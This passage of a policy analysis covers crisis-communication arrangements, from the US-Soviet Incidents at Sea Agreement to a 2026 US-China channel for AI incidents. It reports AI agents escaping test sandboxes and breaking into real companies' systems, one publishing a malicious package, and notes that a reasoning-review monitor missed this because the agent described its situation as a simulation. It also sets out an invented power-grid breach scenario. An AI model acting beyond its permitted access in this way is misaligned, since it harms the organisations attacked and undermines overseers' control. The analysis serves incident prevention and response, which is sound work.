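The annual meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the Harlan County, an American ship sent to observe a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meetings existed to deal with such complaints, and that a postponement might let Moscow claim that the United States had broken the agreement. The meeting took place on schedule,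 though the Americans declined the usual lavish entertainment (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). China, by contrast, cancelled its maritime safety talks with the United States in 2022.

### Did the agreement reduce the number of incidents?

Chai reports more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983. Pedrozo also gives a fall from 100 to 40 a year, but dates it to two years after the agreement took effect. These may be the same figures with different dates, and "serious" and "potentially dangerous" may not mean the same thing. The count fell by about 60 per cent on either account, but an abrupt fall by 1974 would be stronger evidence of the agreement's effect than a gradual one over a decade.

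The count also does not adjust for how often the fleets met. If encounters doubled while incidents fell from 100 to 40, the risk in each encounter fell by 80 per cent rather than 60. If encounters halved, it fell by only 20 per cent.

The agreement is not the only possible reason the navies behaved more carefully. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) gives three reasons why both sides wanted it. They feared that a collision could escalate, perhaps to nuclear war. Each was watching the other's fleet in similar ways, so both had surveillance ships to protect. And their political relations were improving. Any of these might have made the navies more careful without an agreement. According to an interpreter at the talks, Soviet commanders were also worried about the skills of their younger captains. They could have ordered those captains to keep their distance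 without an agreement. Incidents had already dropped in late 1968 and 1969, after American complaints but before any agreement, though they rose again in 1970.

Better relations cannot explain the whole fall in incidents, because there were still far fewer than before in 1983, when relations were bad again. In October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war, there were no serious incidents between them. The most persuasive evidence comes from John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, who said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had an interest in praising his own service's work, but he was describing complaints that led to specific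 changes, which is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a fall in the total number of incidents.

The agreement therefore probably reduced dangerous encounters, but it is much less certain that it prevented a war. By one account, more than 200 American airmen died in incidents with Soviet forces between 1945 and 1960, and none of those incidents led to a war between the superpowers. Redden and Saunders think that incidents at sea were more dangerous because large fleets operated close together and an exchange of fire could spread before leaders intervened. That is plausible, but no such escalation occurred.

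### Why the same rules may not restrain China

Other countries copied the agreement. Twelve NATO members signed one with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The United States and China have only a looser 1998 agreement to consult on maritime safety, which lacks detailed rules for ships. They later added a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air, and both accept international rules against collisions.

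Redden and Saunders thought the maritime rules in place in 2012 were adequate and saw Chinese motives as the problem. China wants American surveillance ships and aircraft to leave the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, where Washington claims a right to operate. Dangerous manoeuvres make the surveillance riskier and might persuade the United States to do less of it. One Chinese officer told Americans at a dialogue that his side valued its people's safety but put national security first. Rules against collisions restrain only navies that want to avoid collisions, so they don't stop a government from using the risk of one as leverage. The Soviet Union behaved similarly in 1988, when its ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea in waters it claimed as its own.

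Pedrozo adds that a pact between navies would not cover most of the harassment, which between 2005 and 2009 came mainly from China's maritime and fisheries agencies. In March 2009 two cargo ships tried to snag the cable of an American surveillance ship, the Impeccable, and then stopped in front of it. Pedrozo also objected that an agreement would treat China's navy as the equal of America's, though China then had no aircraft carriers. That objection is weaker now that China has several.

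An agreement could eventually become more attractive to Beijing as China's navy grows, because a navy that sends its own surveillance ships abroad has more to gain from rules that protect them. Redden and Saunders suggested that China's attitude might change between 2022 and 2027, as its fleet operated farther from home. The cancelled talks of 2022 suggest that this benefit had not yet outweighed China's objections.

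### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carry routine messages between Washington and Moscow, so the link is tested and staff know how to use it before a crisis. The two governments agreed in September 1987 to set up a centre in each capital, with regular meetings between them. The centres mostly exchange notices required by treaties, such as warnings of missile launches, in standard formats. Staff learn what normal traffic looks like, and a launch that Moscow has announced in advance is less likely to cause alarm.

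In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents as well. Before the 2016 US election, President Barack Obama used the cyber link to warn Moscow against interfering, according to Walker and Facini. By then, Russian hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. The warning might have deterred something worse, but we do not know what Moscow would have done without it. It also differed from a launch notice, because both sides want a missile test to cause no alarm, while a government accused of deliberate hacking has good reason to deny it.

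The centres are therefore a better model for handling accidents than for handling accusations. They also show why regular messages would be useful on any US-China channel for AI incidents, since officials who exchange a test message every week will notice if the other side stops replying.

### The opening moves of 300 crises

Case histories cannot show how often an early message might have made a difference. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) covers all 300 international crises from 1963 to 2019, in which leaders faced a threat to basic values, limited time and a greater chance of fighting. It divides the start of each crisis into three moves: a challenger triggers the crisis, the defender responds, and the challenger responds in turn. The researchers classify each move as violent or non-violent and estimate what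 makes the second and third moves violent, analyzing the two together to allow for unobserved causes that influence both.

They tested 18 hypotheses and confirmed five. A defender was more likely to respond peacefully to a non-violent trigger if the challenger had high military spending or many allies, perhaps because restraint by a strong state does not look like weakness. Both sides were also more likely to show restraint when the responding state had an ally with many other alliances, since such an ally has reason to fear being dragged into a war. A challenger with a good human rights record was more likely to remain peaceful after the defender responded peacefully.

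Contrary to what the researchers expected, states were more likely to answer violence with violence when the stakes were low, possibly because neither side thought the fighting would spread. In 36 of the 300 crises, all three moves were violent even though the states involved saw little threat to themselves. Many of these were border disputes.

Five confirmations out of 18 is a modest result. If none of the effects were real, about one of 18 independent tests would still be confirmed by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The study also covers only disputes that became crises, so it leaves out those that a quiet message settled before that point.

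The study provides no evidence for or against hotlines, which are not among the explanatory variables it lists. Those are characteristics such as military spending, alliances, democracy and human rights. It does suggest that a call would need to come early. If the first two or three moves set the course of a crisis, a reply after a week, as in 1999, will often come too late. The study also suggests that a weaker state might hesitate to send a conciliatory message, because its rival could take it as a sign of weakness.

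### Secret successes and missing comparisons

Governments have never published a full list of hotline messages. Leaders may have kept successful uses secret to avoid embarrassing a rival who backed down, or publicised them to look statesmanlike. Unanswered calls are easier to discover because the caller often complains. The public record of US-China calls may therefore look worse than the full record, though it is hard to imagine a secret success that would outweigh the known refusals.

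Comparing countries with and without hotlines would not show whether hotlines prevent war either, because rivals that fear a war are the most likely to install one. India and Pakistan have had a military hotline since 1971 and fought again in 1999. China and India agreed on a leaders' hotline in 2010, but their troops fought a deadly border clash in 2020. These cases show only that a hotline does not guarantee peace. Experiments can provide better evidence, although their participants do not risk a real war.

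The record supports having hotlines, mainly because they cost little and may have helped in 1967. It does not show that they have prevented a war, and there is good reason to doubt that Beijing would answer in the first hours of a confrontation. There is stronger evidence that the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked, but only in reducing dangerous encounters between navies that both wanted fewer of them.

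A hotline might be most valuable after a nuclear war had begun, when other ways of communicating could fail. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, and that one in five such wars would escalate from a million deaths to a billion. A hotline that prevented one in 1,000 of those escalations would save about 2,000 lives a year on average. These numbers are guesses, and a line that carried threats could lead to as many deaths if it caused one extra escalation for every 1,000. The line would also have to keep working during the war. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that the Washington-Moscow link might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991. The two governments have since replaced the old equipment with secure email over satellite and fibre-optic cable, but they have not revealed whether it could withstand a nuclear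 attack.

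## What have the United States and China agreed about AI emergencies?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, meaning a communication link and procedures for telling each other about AI incidents. By early December there was no public sign that the channel had opened. An AI incident here means a malfunction, theft, misuse or unexpected act of an AI system that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The two governments have not published their own definition. Their other agreements on AI risk are promises to talk and two statements about keeping humans in charge of weapons.

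### The first talks, 2023 to 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The South China Morning Post had reported a few days earlier that the two leaders would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such ban. They also agreed to resume high-level military talks, which China had broken off in 2022.

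The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, while a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without a second meeting.

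The Geneva talks achieved little, partly because American officials had ruled out the most obvious subjects in advance. They said they would not negotiate over export controls, the subject China most wanted to discuss, and were not seeking joint research. That left the two sides to exchange views, with no shared task that would give either a reason to meet again.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so China's agreement was the new development.

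The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system. It is also narrow, since it requires only that a human make the decision. If warning software mistook a cloud of debris for 200 missiles, a president with ten minutes to respond could meet that requirement while relying on the software's error.

### Beijing and New York, 2026

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 19 May 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. In September, the Chinese government listed the establishment of the dialogue as a new result. Some websites report that the two leaders signed an AI safety pact in Beijing in May, but neither Guo nor the Chinese government mentioned a pact in these statements.

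The promise of a dialogue drew mixed reactions. An analysis published by Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's introduction to its forum of specialists referred to the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels.

Trade negotiators discussed AI in New York on 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American one, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation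 mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This is probably why both governments later announced a "next" exchange rather than a first one.

Bessent and He had already negotiated on trade for their leaders, so they could probably get decisions faster than the Geneva delegations. But officials who also bargain over tariffs can more easily give up progress on AI safety in exchange for something else.

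### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on the 25th, and Beijing published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the AI passages from both, which differ by only a few words.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
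|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | To be established, for "SI incidents" | To be established, for "AI incidents" |

In both versions, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the channel is for incidents. The dates differ slightly, but a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording.

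The difference over names could matter more. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump dislikes the older term. But Beijing used "AI" throughout its list of results, and Chinese state media were still using it in November.

The two versions cover the same incidents if "super intelligence" is only Washington's new word for AI. But researchers usually use the term for systems far beyond human ability. An official who read it that way might not report a fault in an ordinary model that helps run a power grid, although Beijing would expect a warning. That reading is unlikely, but a shared definition would rule it out.

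Neither government sees the dialogue as a place to write global AI rules, because Washington doesn't want such rules and Beijing wants to negotiate them elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. When a journalist asked Guo on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, he replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for that, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

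### A separate memorandum for the militaries

The AI channel is separate from a planned agreement between the two armed forces. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI as the seventh numbered item. Below the list, the ministry adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", so the memorandum was still to be negotiated in September.

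The two arrangements could overlap. If a software failure caused a Chinese naval drone to ram an American ship, the collision would be both an AI incident and a military crisis. Chinese engineers might want to report a malfunction through the AI channel while naval officers blamed the American captain through the military one. The governments have not said publicly which message would take precedence.

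A separate AI channel might stay open when Beijing suspends military contacts, but that is far from certain. When China cancelled military talks over Taiwan in August 2022, it also suspended cooperation on climate change and drug enforcement, which were unrelated to the dispute.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November, before the leaders' next meeting, Bessent described a dialogue in Shenzhen where the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later the channel was still under development, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

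Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The official Chinese account, by contrast, does not mention an agreement on military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, although the same article reports that "the two sides agreed" on another point.

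Bessent's version goes much further than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, but it rests on one official's remarks in an interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The broader wording would rule out a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, while the narrower wording would allow it. Until the two governments publish a common text, the Lima statement is the firmer commitment.

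The phrase "minimum guardrails" has even less support. It comes from an unsigned BigGo Finance article, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reports that the leaders agreed to establish such guardrails but does not list any. Neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report of the Bessent interview uses the phrase, which may be a loose description of the point about human control. BigGo Finance also reports that the leaders agreed to maintain the trade truce, whereas AsiaOne reports that the truce's future appeared to depend on their next meeting, in Miami in mid-December.

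It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. BigGo Finance reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence. Either government might count that conversation as the exchange, but neither appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December.

The channel probably isn't operating yet. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne mentions it in reporting on the summit, and Bessent would have had good reason to announce its opening. The governments could have begun testing it in secret, but a channel also helps to reassure people outside government, who would need to know it exists.

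### What is still unsettled in public

After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. These questions were still open on 17 November. According to EconoTimes (2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*), Bessent had said by then that each government should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own country's models was involved in a serious incident. But the two governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

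The threshold matters because AI incidents of uncertain seriousness are already happening. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Washington might consider that serious, but it would not clearly threaten American or Chinese national security. Under the proposal that American officials made in New York, they might have no reason to tell Beijing. A high threshold could leave the channel unused for years, though a low one would produce more alerts and embarrassment.

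Bessent's description also covers only warnings from the country whose model is involved. That suits an accident that the developer notices first, but is less helpful if the victim notices first and wants an explanation. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said people are using them in cyberattacks. If Washington raised such an attack through the channel, it would be making an accusation, and Beijing has not said it would have to reply.

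Models with published weights make responsibility harder to assign. If criminals in a third country use a downloaded Chinese model to attack a hospital, Beijing and the developer may both be unaware of it.

Who handles an alert affects how quickly a government can respond and how well it understands the problem. A trade official would know whom to call in the other capital but might not be able to judge a technical report. A specialist could judge the report but might lack the authority to reply. It is also unclear whether the government that receives an alert would have to confirm receipt, keep the information secret or warn its own companies, or whether it could do nothing. The sender takes a risk too, because describing the fault could help a rival exploit it.

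### How much is the dialogue worth?

Supporters see the September agreement as a modest but useful first step. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an attempt to make the relationship depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

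Geneva is a counterexample, since there was no second meeting. The new dialogue has closer support from the leaders and a specific task in the channel, which Geneva lacked. But it may be just as vulnerable to a political quarrel. Guo called continued AI exchanges "integral" to the constructive relationship that Beijing wants with Washington, so Beijing may suspend them when relations are bad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already see threats to the current goodwill in new American chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington.

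Sceptics can argue that the agreement is mostly symbolic because it has no published threshold, staff or procedures. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. That contrast is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems, because a government can oppose global rules and still want a warning from its rival.

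It is also too early to call the channel a failure. The first Washington-Moscow hotline opened more than eight months after the United States proposed it, and Washington's AI proposal was less than three months old in early December. The lack of public detail is a better reason for doubt. The US-Soviet hotline memorandum, signed in June 1963, specified the cable route and the equipment at each end, but nothing comparable is public for the AI channel. A published threshold or a successful test message would reassure sceptics more than another summit statement.

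A third view is that Beijing is using the dialogue to seek concessions on chips. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged in May that China was trying to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. China could do so by offering to cooperate on safety and then warning that new controls would endanger that cooperation. Its complaints in Geneva and the choice of trade negotiators in New York fit this view.

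So far, however, China has gained little from any such strategy. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. China may also fear an AI accident while seeking easier access to chips.

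People in both countries have suspected the other side of using AI safety for advantage. When prominent Americans called for stricter limits on AI in September, Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese state-backed media called one American AI executive's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. These accusations contradict each other about who would benefit, and the two governments agreed to the channel within weeks. The suspicion about chips would be much stronger if Beijing refused to open the channel until Washington relaxed its export controls, but there is no public report of such a demand.

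## How would AI crisis rules work in practice?

The September agreement between the United States and China left open what would count as an AI incident, who would staff the communication channel and what a warning would contain. Some of the most detailed public answers come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Shortly after the Beijing summit in May, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh) outlined a design for the channel. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) then proposed a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. After the two governments agreed to a channel, an IAPS memo recommended written messages in a standard format.

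### The IAPS design

Elmgren and Koh limit the channel to sudden AI incidents that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's accuracy doesn't qualify. With this limit, officials would know that any emergency notice needs immediate attention.

Speed is the clearest reason to build a new link. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps without supervision, can do a great deal of damage in that time. Anthropic found that the runs involved in four break-ins during tests of its own models each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

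Existing hotlines also connect people who may not be able to judge a technical report. Elmgren and Koh therefore propose a diplomatic host and a technical host at each end of the channel. In Washington, these could be the State Department, which already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center link, and CAISI, which tests models and knows their developers. In Beijing, they could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator. The CAC might also lead on the Chinese side, which would bring the messages closer to people who understand them.

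Paired agencies may still be unable to act quickly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders can create a channel by agreeing to one, but that it will achieve little unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step. The two governments may also choose different agencies to host the channel, since trade negotiators handled the AI talks in New York.

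Civilian hosts might keep the channel open when Beijing cuts military contacts, though the 2022 suspensions, which went beyond military contacts, suggest that the protection is only partial. The channel would also exclude attacks attributed to a state, because the accused government will probably deny responsibility, and one side may stop answering if the channel is used mainly for accusations.

Notices would be voluntary, because a duty to report would require a way to catch a government that ignored it, and neither country is likely to let the other inspect its AI companies. But a government could then keep quiet about anything embarrassing. The Future Society (2026) lists the difficulty of encouraging disclosure among the main problems in managing AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh also recognise that China might demand concessions for taking part. They think the best safeguard is for both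 governments to fear AI accidents about equally, and they note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

The rules have three tiers, which draw on an industry distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions, and reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. For two governments, this suggests regular messages in normal times, a formal notice when an incident passes the threshold, and frequent contact while both deal with the damage. The regular messages would keep the link working, as routine notices do for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

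### The break-ins of 2026

Several AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face was dealing with the intrusion on 11 July and knew by 16 July that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

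The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three break-ins it found. In each test, the model, Claude, was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

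Other developers had similar problems. One of Meta's models hacked another company after a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular, a firm also involved in the other developers' incidents, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately gave Claude internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

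Most of these cases would probably fall below the IAPS threshold, since a stolen database is serious for its owner but doesn't call for a large-scale response. Together, though, the cases showed that several leading developers could not reliably keep their agents inside a test. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado argue that definitions of an incident should cover such patterns as well as single events. The regular messages could include information about these patterns without setting off an emergency.

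### An invented incident, hour by hour

None of these tests is known to have reached a power company. But a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned that the same testing gaps could let a future model compromise critical infrastructure. Suppose an American developer asks an agent to steal a file from a fictional electricity company whose name happens to match that of a real one in eastern China.

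**Hour 0.** A configuration error lets the agent reach the internet. It finds the real company's website, guesses an administrator's password and gets into the office network.

**Hour 5.** The agent has copied staff passwords and reached a server that passes data between the offices and the control room. A monitoring program at the developer flags a connection to an address outside the test. The power company has noticed nothing. This is realistic, because neither of the first two victims Anthropic managed to contact had detected the intrusion.

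**At hour 6**, the engineer on call stops the run and saves the records. A wrong decision at this point could delay the response by days. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

**Hour 8.** The developer works out who owns the address and calls CAISI. In reality, a cautious company might consult its lawyers for a day first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Congress has passed no law on how to report AI incidents, and that state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face.

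**At hour 10**, CAISI's specialists cannot rule out that the agent changed something in the control room or left a program behind. A State Department duty officer decides to notify Beijing. The officer needs standing authority to do this, because finding someone senior enough to approve the message could take longer than all the technical work.

**Hour 11.** The first message goes out. It gives the Chinese side enough to protect the network, but little about the American model.

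| The first message includes | The first message leaves out |
|---|---|
| The power company's name, and the addresses and times of the connections | The model's name and abilities |
| The accounts that the agent used | The test instructions and the design of the safeguards |
| When the developer stopped the run | Any theory about why the agent behaved as it did |
| What is still unknown, including whether a program remains | Blame or legal liability |
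| A contact and the time of the next update | Details of other tests |

The message leaves out explanations because early ones are often wrong. In July, Anthropic called its models' break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, after a fuller investigation, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its earlier claims about what they believed had been too strong. If Washington told Beijing on the first day that an agent had made an innocent mistake, then corrected that account two months later, Beijing might take the correction as evidence that Washington had lied.

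The Chinese desk then has to check that the message is genuine. The State Department signs it with a secret digital key, and the desk checks the signature with a matching public key that officials handed over in person when they set up the channel. An officer also calls back on a separate line and asks for a code from the latest test message. These checks show who sent the message, but not whether it is true. The power company can help check that by comparing the connection times with its own records.

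**By hour 12**, the Chinese desk has confirmed receipt, and a CAC specialist has called the power company. Engineers disconnect the server, replace the passwords and run the control room without the link.

**Hour 14.** The engineers find all the connections listed in the message and a login from an unlisted address. The CAC asks about it through the channel. Two hours later, the Americans reply that their agent never used that address. The second intruder could be a criminal or an American spy, and the channel has no procedure for determining which.

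**Hour 24.** The engineers have found no hidden program, and the two sides schedule a technical review. If Washington had instead requested a call over the Defense Telephone Link at hour 11, the two sides would have first spoken at hour 59.

If a Chinese AI agent entered an American power company, the weak points would be different. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents as of July 2025, so Beijing might learn of the break-in sooner. But a Chinese official might wait for the leadership to approve the wording of a notice that admitted an intrusion into American infrastructure. Elmgren and Koh want notices to reach technical staff without first going up the political chain, but that is easier to arrange for receiving notices than for sending ones that admit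 an intrusion.

### Late detection and false alarms

The developer in the invented case notices after five hours, but the real developers took much longer. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January, and the company found it in August. It had found the other three, which dated back as far as April, on 23 and 24 July, and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. OpenAI had a warning even before the June alert, when one of its teams saw models reaching the open internet in late May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

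Better monitoring would have saved more of this time than a faster link between governments, which would have saved almost none. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old cases, those that can block an action while it is under way reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the booby-trapped package because the reasoning described the environment as a simulation. An agent's mistaken account of its situation can therefore mislead a monitor that relies on that account.

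Existing reporting rules are also too slow for an emergency. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency the power to coordinate emergency containment and demand the information it needs. The United States has taken a gentler approach so far. SecurityWeek reports that three federal agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents.

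More monitoring also produces more false alarms. After missing the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, but a closer review by Claude found only the four incidents the company already knew about. If automatic alerts went straight to Beijing, officials there would soon ignore them, so a specialist has to review the evidence first, as CAISI does in the example, even though this adds a few hours.

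### What a notice proves, and what silence suggests

A government that attacked on purpose could also send a notice calling the attack an accident. Whether the receiver should believe a notice depends on how likely an attacker is to send one. Suppose Chinese officials find 100 intrusions from American addresses, of which 30 were deliberate and 70 accidental. If Washington sends notices for half of the deliberate ones, to disguise them, and for 90 per cent of the accidents, Beijing receives 15 false notices and 63 true ones. A notice then lowers the chance that an intrusion was deliberate from 30 to 19 per cent.

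A notice that lists every account the agent used is more convincing, because a spy who sent it would lose access to the network. The second row of the table assumes that attackers send such a notice only 10 per cent of the time. The third also assumes that developers detect only half of their accidents in time to send one.

| Situation | Chance of an attack after a notice | Chance of an attack after silence |
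|---|---|---|
| Notice without details | 19% | 68% |
| Notice that gives up access | 5% | 79% |
| Same, but half of accidents go undetected | 9% | 41% |

As a channel becomes more reliable, silence looks more suspicious. After several years of prompt notices, Beijing might mistake an accident for an attack because the American developer responsible hadn't noticed it. One solution is to let the victim ask about an incident without accusing anyone, for example "Are any of your developers running a test that connects to these addresses?" The other government could reply that it was checking, which might delay any retaliation by a few hours. Allowing such questions would also give the victim a role that Bessent's description of the channel leaves out.

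Questions like this would be especially useful when nobody knows who is responsible for an attack. The IAPS design excludes attacks attributed to a state, but attribution takes time. For five days after Hugging Face learned that an AI agent had attacked it, the public did not know whose agent it was. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide during those days whether to use the channel or treat the incident as an American attack. A workable rule would let either side use the channel until one of them formally blamed the other's government.

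It is harder to deal with a government that chooses not to reply. The refused calls described earlier suggest that Beijing might stop replying during a dispute over Taiwan, when misreading an intrusion would be most dangerous. An American diplomat working on AI safety warns in a ChinaTalk essay that mechanisms can go unused even after both sides have set them up. Regular test messages would reveal this in advance, but Beijing could also easily skip one as a protest.

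A written notice has an advantage over a telephone hotline because it can be useful even if nobody replies. In the example, the power company is safer as soon as a Chinese specialist reads the message and disconnects the server. Beijing could act on the notice without publicly acknowledging it. Godek and Elmgren base their wider dialogue on the two countries' maritime safety talks, which they regard as evidence that regular meetings with a narrow agenda can last. But China cancelled those talks in 2022, so it makes sense to keep the emergency channel working even when the meetings have stopped.

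### Notices that reveal a weakness

A government that reports an accident also tells its rival something about its technology. If the United States reported that an American AI model had broken into a rival's power company, it would reveal that the model was capable of this and that its developer had failed to contain it. Leaving out the model's name would hide little if only a few companies had models that capable. The government has to weigh these disclosures against the risk that the victim will discover the intrusion anyway and think it was deliberate.

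The problem is worse if the agent found a new flaw in widely used software, as OpenAI's models did. The Chinese power company needs to know about the flaw to protect itself, but then the CAC would know too. Chinese intelligence might also find out and could use the flaw against American companies before they had patched it. Washington could first tell the software's maker and send Beijing only a temporary fix, such as an instruction to switch off one feature, but even that would give a skilled engineer a good idea of where to look for the flaw.

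MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want governments to start with regular exchanges between technical experts before trying to agree on red lines for AI-enabled cyberattacks. They would still accept a commitment to get in touch about urgent developments between meetings. The IAPS channel requires little more, because it is voluntary and doesn't limit what either country may build. Its technical details matter more than its legal status, and officials could test them in simulated incidents before relying on them in a real one.

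### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

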